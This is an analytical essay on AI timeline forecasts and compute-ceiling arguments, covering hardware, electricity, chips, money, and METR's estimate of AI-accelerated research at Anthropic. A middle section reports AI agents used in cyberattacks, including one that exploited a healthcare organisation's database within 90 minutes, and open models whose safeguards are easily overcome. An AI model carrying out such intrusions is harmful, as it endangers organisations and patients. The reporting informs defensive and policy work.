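Dettmers (2015) mentioned headlines about superhuman AI by 2030 and the possible extinction of humanity, but disputed only the date. He told one reader that AGI would take at least a century and that people could "hope" for it then. Hameroff also used his figures to argue about timing.

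Moravec expected machines to surpass people and eventually replace them, and he did not treat the decades before such machines arrived as a reason for calm. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage in which he compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, northern mammals wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

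### Joy's thirty years

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, used the same kind of hardware forecast to raise the alarm. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, and intelligent machines had always seemed very far away to him. Then progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, persuaded him that computers could keep improving for another 30 years. He wrote that by 2030 manufacturers would probably mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that much power would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

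Moravec had estimated the same millionfold gap, and closing it in 30 years matches the slower of his two rates. A million times the 500 MIPS that AI programs had in 1998 is 5 × 10^14 operations per second. That is five times Moravec's estimate for the brain but a fortieth of Kurzweil's. Reaching Kurzweil's figure would take another five doublings, or about eight years, unless neural-network calculations were as cheap as Kurzweil assumed.

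Joy's hardware forecast has held up well. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought AI chips with a peak speed of about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, about 350,000 times the 1998 figure. At the recent rate of improvement, the factor will reach a million in about 2028. As with Moravec's forecast, the match depends on counting specialised chips at their peak speed. The improvement came from silicon rather than the molecular electronics Joy expected.

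Joy had less reason to think that intelligent robots would follow as soon as the hardware was ready. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, and by his own account they were "not nearly there yet". He took this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that the future would probably turn out worse than the optimists imagined, though it could also have led him to expect delays.

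Joy had also seen how a distant date can make people stop paying attention. In 1989 he told a conference on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, that scientists had to worry about the ethics of their work. Physicists then convinced him that the technology would not work anytime soon, if at all, and he moved on to internet software. When he reread Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* about ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

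But the physicists' advice was better than the forecast that replaced it. In 2000 Joy thought it quite likely that a breakthrough within 20 years would make possible "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule. The breakthrough had not come by 2020, so a decade spent preparing for assemblers would probably have achieved little.

### The case for waiting

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an essay on when to work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about time, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take.

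Ord imagined someone spending a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might find that another risk mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of AI, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more good. Later researchers might also have tools that made the work easier. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years.

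Joy's essay illustrates the problem. He feared robots that could copy themselves, and thought small groups would need only knowledge, not large facilities, to build them. The most capable AI of 2026 came instead from companies with enormous data centres, so anyone who had spent the 2000s designing safeguards for Joy's robots would have been working on the wrong kind of machine.

Ord still wanted people to start early, but with different work. He recommended finding out which risks matter most, gaining skills and influence, raising money and recruiting. An hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, and money and trained people remain useful if the danger takes an unexpected form. He also supported some early technical research, to test whether a risk was credible and to attract academics to the subject.

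### The case for starting early

Sandberg replied to Krauss that AI does not have to arrive soon to pose a hard problem. Most people who worried about superintelligence took no firm position on the date. They worried because giving a machine the right values looked very difficult. That difficulty alone does not refute Krauss. If preparation takes 20 years and superintelligence is certain to be 120 years away, everyone can safely wait a century before starting. Sandberg's objection holds only if preparation would take much longer or the date is uncertain.

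Even modest doubt about a distant date is enough reason to start preparing. Suppose preparation takes 20 years, the median forecast for advanced AI is 60 years away, and there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 20. If the probability rises evenly between year 20 and year 60, each year of delay in starting adds one percentage point to the chance that AI arrives before preparation is finished.

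| Preparation starts | Preparation ends | Chance that the machines arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 20 | 10% |
| Year 10 | Year 30 | 20% |
| Year 20 | Year 40 | 30% |
| Year 40 | Year 60 | 50% |

Someone who looks only at the median would start in year 40, expecting to finish just in time, and would have an even chance of failing. Each year of delay adds one percentage point to the risk, unless people learn enough during that year to shorten the preparation by a year or more.

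Ord argues that people may learn a great deal while they wait. Suppose work becomes ten times as productive after 25 years, and the preparation then takes only two. It would end in year 27, with a 17 percent chance that the machines had already arrived. Waiting would save 18 years of work and add seven percentage points to the risk. That could be reasonable for a minor danger but terrible for one that threatened everybody's life. In *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) told policymakers to take account of risks to everybody's life even when their probability is low.

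Cotra's forecast was much like this example, with a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, preparations that began in 2020 and took 20 years would have about a 27 percent chance of finishing too late.

Krauss and Dettmers gave dates without probabilities. Waiting would have been justified only if they were very confident that no mistake in their figures could bring the date within the time needed to prepare. Herbert, a reader of Dettmers, found a step that may have inflated his estimate of the brain's computing power about 1,200-fold. An error of that size would make his date some 18 years too late at the faster of the two growth rates he favoured. Sandberg thought that people who call something impossible often mistake conservatism for caution. He thought caution meant accepting that a technology may work and starting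 to check the consequences.

In a note added to the essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to do some technical work early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then. The first researchers on a problem usually make more difference than later ones, so an extra year of work would help most in that case. Early research is therefore a hedge against a forecast that is too late, even if much of the work turns out to be wasted.

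Some preparation also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so hiring more people later can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was less sure how much this mattered, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Governments may need longer to prepare than researchers do. Joy describes the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. The United Nations received the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, in June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, but never adopted it. The opportunity lasted only about three years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. But Joy blames the plan's failure on American politics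 and distrust on both sides, which might have defeated it even if diplomats had had 20 years.

### Harm from weaker machines

Premise 5 also assumes that the danger begins when machines match the brain. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were using the kind of software that security teams had originally built to test their own defences, which lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision.

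*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers using AI exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical criminal could not already obtain. The tools were faster and more thorough than people working without them, learned at once from their failures and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems.

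Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers used older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. One copy of such a model needs far less computing power than the brain has, by most estimates.

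Defenders of premise 5 can fairly reply that this is ordinary crime made quicker and cheaper, since people chose the targets and no machine was pursuing goals of its own. Krauss and Dettmers were writing about machines equal to a human mind, so these attacks don't show that they were wrong. But even a correct date for such machines would not have protected anyone from weaker ones. Joy's fear of small groups also seems more plausible for using AI than for building it. Training a leading model takes a data centre, but once a company releases a model openly, a small group can use it to attack a hospital.

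The attacks also weaken the argument that early work is likely to miss its target. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Organisations had left these weaknesses in place for years and could have fixed them without knowing anything about the AI systems of 2026.

Waiting until a danger is close also works only if people notice it in time. On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that AI was uncovering far more weaknesses but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the rise and said it had begun in September. On 1 December it published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

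## Compute-ceiling arguments made in 2025 and 2026

Krauss and Dettmers based their 2015 arguments on the gap between computers and the brain. Most compute-ceiling arguments made in 2025 and 2026 instead start from existing AI systems and argue that improvement will slow because chips, electricity, money or computing time for experiments will run short. These arguments don't rely on comparisons with the brain, so a mistake about neurons can't move their dates by decades. But they support a weaker conclusion, since a slowdown in 2027 would begin with models that already speed up AI research.

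### The cost of moving data

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, set out the most complete of these arguments on 10 December 2025:

1. To compute something useful, a chip has to bring information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors have made the combining very cheap, but the cost of moving data rises with the square of the distance.
2. Memory therefore takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to use that speed.
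3. Graphics processors reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.
4. Engineers can still improve racks, the cabinets that link many chips together, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Each equal improvement in a model takes a larger multiple of resources than the last. Better chips used to cover the cost, and without them AI companies have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

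He illustrated the first step with a processor's caches, the small memories that hold the data it needs next. The three levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sits farther from the circuits that use it.

The physics is sound, and language models do reach memory limits before arithmetic limits. The 2018 date is harder to defend. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. That measure already accounts for shorter number formats, and tensor cores date from 2017.

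Dettmers could reply that this measures peak arithmetic, which he considers useless if the data arrives too late. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li of Epoch AI, used a measure closer to his concern, combining chip sales with an index of how well chips run trained models. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much work. If new chips were mostly adding arithmetic capacity that memory was too slow to supply with data, the work per unit should have fallen. Some of the gain may have come from better racks, though, which Dettmers expected to keep helping until 2026 or 2027.

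He was also wrong that exponential costs are new. He wrote that companies used to get steady improvement for roughly linear costs, but spending on leading training runs was already growing about 3.5-fold a year and supplied most of the growth in training compute. If chips stopped improving and spending kept rising at that rate, training compute would still grow about 3.5-fold a year. Scaling could end within two years only if money or electricity ran out as well.

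Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini, then the newest leading model, might mark a plateau after which nobody would see meaningful improvements. There was no plateau in 2026. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scoring above the trend of earlier reasoning models. The first of Dettmers's two years is almost over, and the second runs until December 2027.

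Dettmers's claim about hardware will take longer to settle. If racks sold in 2028 and 2029 train and run models no more cheaply than those of 2027, he will have been right, even if companies keep scaling by buying more chips. Another 50 percent improvement each year, with no new number format to explain it, would show he was wrong.

No language model could refute the broader claim in his title, because he counts a system as AGI only if it can do everything people do, including physical work. He thinks the data that robots need is too expensive to collect, and that automating most of the remaining physical jobs isn't worth the cost.

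### Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu answered in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads kernel work at Together AI, which sells computing services for AI. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that companies waste most of their existing hardware's capacity. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and companies running finished models often used less than 10 percent. He thought better software and training with 4-bit numbers could bring the next tenfold gain.

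Together AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it pays Fu to make chips run faster and sells the result. His forecast of a tenfold gain therefore deserves more scrutiny than his figures for current use, which other engineers can measure.

Dettmers could cite those figures as evidence for his own view, since chips that wait for data use little of their peak speed. The two men disagree about how much of the waiting programmers can remove. Even if programmers removed all of it, the gain could happen only once. Raising the use of chips in training from 20 to 60 percent would triple the computation they perform, which equals about eight months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Raising it from 20 to 100 percent would equal about a year of growth.

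Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were barely in use. This argument has held up well. Running at a third of its peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could perform about 16 times as much computation in three months as Grok 4's entire training run used. Companies could therefore train much larger models on existing machines, even if chip design stopped improving.

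### Electricity

No physical resource can grow fivefold a year for long. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so if training compute kept growing at that rate, the largest run of 2030 would need about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP.

Colossus 2 draws about a gigawatt and could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. If AI chips keep doubling in energy efficiency every two years, the same electricity will power about four times as much computation in late 2030.

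| Power for one training run in 2030 | Computation in three months (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Growth per year since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 3 × 10^28 | 70 | 2.3-fold |
| 5 gigawatts | 1.7 × 10^29 | 340 | 3.2-fold |
| 10 gigawatts | 3 × 10^29 | 680 | 3.7-fold |
| 46 gigawatts | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3,100 | 5-fold |

To stay on the trend in training compute, a company would need the output of about 46 large nuclear reactors for a single run. That looks very unlikely by 2030, so growth will probably slow. But a company with 5 gigawatts could still more than triple the compute in its training runs every year. If Dettmers is right and efficiency stops improving, 5 gigawatts would allow a run of about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or growth of 2.4-fold a year.

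Companies can get around part of the electricity limit by training for longer or by linking several sites. Better algorithms also help. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run of 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would match one of about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is a third of Cotra's median for her medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily. A shortage of electricity could therefore slow AI considerably and still allow a system as powerful as the one whose arrival she was trying to forecast.

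The largest sites that companies open in 2027 and 2028 will be the clearest evidence. If none far exceeds a gigawatt, and companies can't train one model across several sites, the first row of the table will be the best guide.

### Chips

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

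At the slower growth rate, a company would need a larger share of the world's AI chips for one of the largest training runs. Training Grok 4 in three months would have taken about 0.6 percent of the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. A run of 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2030 would take 5 percent if the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and 20 percent if it grows 2.5-fold.

Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated how many tokens the world's chips can produce and found that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers, training its next model and running experiments. This may be the best current argument based on chip supply, because it needs no assumption about 2030.

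But shortages also encourage production. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs (AI chips designed with Google) it shipped in a single quarter. Li's figures suggest that the same stock of computing power can serve a growing number of users. The price of renting an older chip should fall as better chips arrive, so if it held steady or rose through 2027, that would point to a lasting shortage.

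Supply limits will also affect some countries before others. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

### Money

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer brought in enough cash to cover their investments and they had to borrow, raise money or draw on savings.

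The commitments and the negative free cash flow can each support either side. The commitments suggest that growth will continue for several years, since companies can't easily get out of contracts. But the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to spending in any one year. Negative free cash flow shows that two of the richest companies in the world can no longer pay for this spending out of income.

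The growth rates suggest roughly when money might run short. New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much capacity each year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, investment in AI data centres would rise from about 1 percent of US output at the end of 2025 to about 3 percent by the end of 2027 and 8 percent by the end of 2029, ignoring economic growth and the fact that some of the data centres are abroad. Unless AI earns enough to cover spending on that scale, growth in spending will have to slow before 2030.

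Dettmers's argument about chips would matter most once budgets stop rising. While budgets rise quickly, growth would only slow if chips stopped improving. After that, new capacity can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which is about 50 percent a year at the recent rate and zero if he is right.

He also argued that the companies that spend the most could lose customers, and therefore income, to small developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he said were reaching the level of the leading models with far fewer resources. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a later version of one of the open models he had praised, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If cheap models are good enough for most paid work, the largest data centres will be harder to pay for. Company accounts for 2027 and 2028 should show whether income from AI is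 catching up with investment or lenders are having to cover a growing gap.

### Faster researchers and scarce experiments

A shortage of computing power may also limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Some forecasters expect a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find better algorithms, use them to become better researchers and improve rapidly without new chips. Davidson and several others have modeled it.

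O’Shei (2026) made the usual objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. He argued that AI may let a team write and debug its code in hours instead of days, but the team still needs computing time, electricity and clean data to test an idea, so faster work only lengthens the queue for the machines.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power. A researcher with more time can analyse old results more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or stop a failing run early, and so get more from each experiment. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C, and that both start at 1. The table shows what happens to progress when AI multiplies L while C stays the same.

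| How labour and computing combine | Rate of progress | With 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | (L + C) / 2 | 5.5 | No limit |
| Each can partly replace the other | √(L × C) | 3.2 | No limit |
| Each is a poor replacement for the other | 2 / (1/L + 1/C) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Neither can replace the other | The smaller of L and C | 1 | 1 |

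In the last two rows, no amount of AI labour can more than double the pace. The same reasoning applies to how researchers divide their day. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader imagined a team that had spent half its time writing code and could not use AI for the other half of its work. Even if code took no time to write, the team could do only twice as much of that other work, so it would have a use for only twice as much code.

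Forecasters have disagreed about which row is most accurate. In 2025 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that algorithmic progress grows in proportion to computing, so in their model AI labour can do little to make up for a slowdown in chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used a rule close to the second row, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. Under his rule, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress. Yet he expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

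### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

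Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

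Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies about labour. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is easier to follow with the growth rates that Alexander took from Epoch AI:

1. Effective compute normally grows about 10.7-fold a year, with about 3.6-fold coming from physical computation and 3-fold from algorithms.
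2. Two years of progress in one would be growth of about 115-fold. If physical computation still supplies only 3.6-fold, algorithms must supply 32-fold, which is normally more than three years' worth. Cotra's own estimate was that algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast.
3. She assumed the square-root rule in the second row of the table. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
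4. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guessed that it had grown about tenfold by October.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated the gain at about twelvefold. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and she thought the gain could plausibly be substantially larger or smaller.

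If METR's main estimate is right, the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument look wrong. In the third row of the table, unlimited labour can only double the pace of research, but algorithms seem to have improved about three times as fast. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is consistent with the third row, because it requires algorithms to have improved only about 1.9 times as fast. And if it takes ten times the labour to double overall progress, computing is already holding AI research back considerably.

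The comparison also assumes that Anthropic's researchers had no more computing power for experiments than the old trend would have given them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubted this, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more machines. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but experiments can use other machines. If AI quadrupled labour and Anthropic quadrupled computing for experiments, progress under Greenblatt's rule would be four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and computing 1.9. After allowing for an increase of this kind, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. He concluded that limits on computing for research could be an effective form of regulation, which makes sense only if a shortage of computing does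 slow progress.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors.

Some algorithmic progress may also depend on growing hardware, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave an invented example of a method that makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory that keeps enlarging its runs will gain more and more from such methods and may credit its researchers, but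 the improvement would stop if the hardware stopped growing. Davidson thought the effect was real but probably small, because AI companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months and their training runs don't grow enough in that time to change the result much.

Dettmers had written that even a superintelligence could do little to improve the design of neural networks, because the standard design was already close to its physical limit. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute makes that claim doubtful. But Dettmers had also warned that hardware would become a liability if better software brought larger gains than scale, and the same finding makes that warning more plausible.

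### Choosing better experiments

AI could also ease the bottleneck by learning more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. In each attempt, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI coder ran the experiments in every attempt, using a single H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computing. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

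The score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The scores of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since.

This would change the earlier table because researchers would get more out of the same computing power, C. If each experiment is worth 2.3 of the previous ones and labour grows tenfold, the square-root rule gives 4.8 times the progress instead of 3.2. Even if labour and computing can't replace each other at all, progress is 2.3 times as fast instead of unchanged. These figures are rough because the test measured how much sooner a model finishes on one chip, whereas large laboratories run many experiments at once.

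Other results from the same test are less impressive. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the models' solutions, and it found nothing in them that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four tasks with the scoring method hidden, as it usually is in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

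Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking luck for progress does little harm on one chip, but it could lead a laboratory to waste a very expensive training run.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments that others had already run. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time on the experiment. The best models had closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the next score would equal the last one and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. This suggests that thinking can replace some experiments,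 but that the change will be slow.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at experiments on one chip carries over to research on thousands, which people who believe in a computing bottleneck doubt. A version of the test with hundreds of chips and no scoring method, judged by the final result, would be a much better guide.

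Records of how laboratories divide their computing power would help even more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a company allocates its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI, and gives a first set for Anthropic. With several years of such figures from several companies, outsiders could look for periods when AI labour grew quickly but computing power for experiments did not. The bottleneck argument would fail if algorithms kept improving at the faster rate in those periods, while O’Shei would be right if they improved faster only when researchers also got more machines.

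## How much weight the record can bear

Several compute-ceiling arguments have held up poorly, but dismissing the next one for that reason alone could be a mistake. The list of failures is short, some of them may repeat the same error, and people may remember them only because they failed.

### Counting the failures

Take five of them. Thagard, Hameroff, Krauss and Dettmers (in 2015) all relied on very high figures for the brain's computing power, and AI systems now do difficult intellectual work on far less. Cotra expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a run like this into a probability for the next case. His rule of succession is:

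chance of success = (past successes + 1) / (past tries + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every claim has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance are equally likely before the first claim is tested. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of failures never brings the estimate to zero. After five failures in five claims, it gives the next claim a 1 in 7 chance of success, or about 14 percent.

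The record has only five cases, so if a judge decided that one of them was a success, the chance would double to 2 in 7.

The five cases are also less independent than they look. Thagard and Dettmers were both answering Kurzweil, and Hameroff was answering forecasts like his. All three, like Krauss, judged how far AI had to go by a very high estimate of the brain's computing power. If their four arguments count as one mistake, the record has only two independent cases, and the rule gives 1 in 4.

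The list may also be unfair to sceptics, because people repeat forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget the ones that came true. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a correct forecast from 1963. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that the brain had some ten billion neurons, while computers could simulate networks of a few thousand at best. He expected no spectacular results from such networks within a decade or two. Hardware was only part of his reason, since he also thought nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements even if they had them.

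If old journals contain ten forgotten claims that came true, adding them to the five failures raises the chance to 11 in 17, or 65 percent. That figure would mostly reflect claims about the next decade or two, which are easier to get right than claims about the next century. Two better-known forecasts were at least partly right. Zhirnov and colleagues expected heat to force a choice between more transistors and faster ones, and Carey expected the rapid growth in AI experiments to end soon. Adding only those two to the five failures gives a chance of 1 in 3.

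Finally, none of the five forecasts gave a date that has already passed. Krauss's arithmetic gives 2135, Dettmers preferred 2078, Cotra's median was 2052, and Thagard and Hameroff gave no date. Events have contradicted a premise in each argument, but a forecast with a wrong premise can still get the date right. Someone who counted only dates that had passed would have no tries to count, and the rule would give its starting value of 1 in 2.

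None of these figures depends on the reasons behind a new argument. An engineer who has counted the world's chip factories gets the same 1 in 7 as someone who has multiplied the number of proteins by the number of neurons. The record can therefore supply only a starting estimate, which should be adjusted based on the evidence for the new argument.

A 1 in 7 chance that the new argument is right is the same as odds of 1 to 6. If the argument comes with measurements that are 12 times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong, multiplying gives odds of 12 to 6, or a 67 percent chance that it is right. Starting from 1 in 4, the same measurements give 80 percent. The way of counting old cases changes the answer by 13 percentage points, while the new evidence changes it by more than 50. The starting estimate matters much more if the new argument has little evidence behind it.

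### Forecasts that came too early

Other forecasters expected AI far too soon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. By 2012, 15 of those dates had passed without it. Laplace's rule would give the next such forecast a 1 in 17 chance of being right, but the count was almost certain to contain only failures. A forecast that is too late can't fail until AI arrives, so by 2012 only forecasts that were too early could have failed.

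Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. It has some truth, since 34 of the 95 forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They found less support for the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 forecasts by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

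Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported, as one of their main results, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

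Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by profession. Of the forecasts by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 percent put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers and 13 percent of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small but seem to differ.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection. Its editors removed duplicates and biased entries and added a few missing forecasts, for a total of 65. The six forecasts made before 1980 all expected AI sooner than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time. Forecasts made before and after 2000 were similar. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, probably because people with surprising views are more eager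 to publish them.

Even the cleaned collection is a narrow sample. Muehlhauser traced about 70 percent of its forecasts to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A search by people in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

He also found reason to doubt some of the famous accounts of early optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and the 42 percent who expected it to take more than 50 years were right.

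Some people really were optimistic, though. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for such machines to about 1994.

Forecasters often saw computing power as a reason to expect human-level AI. The collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, when few experts were discussing human-level AI. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the level of the brain.

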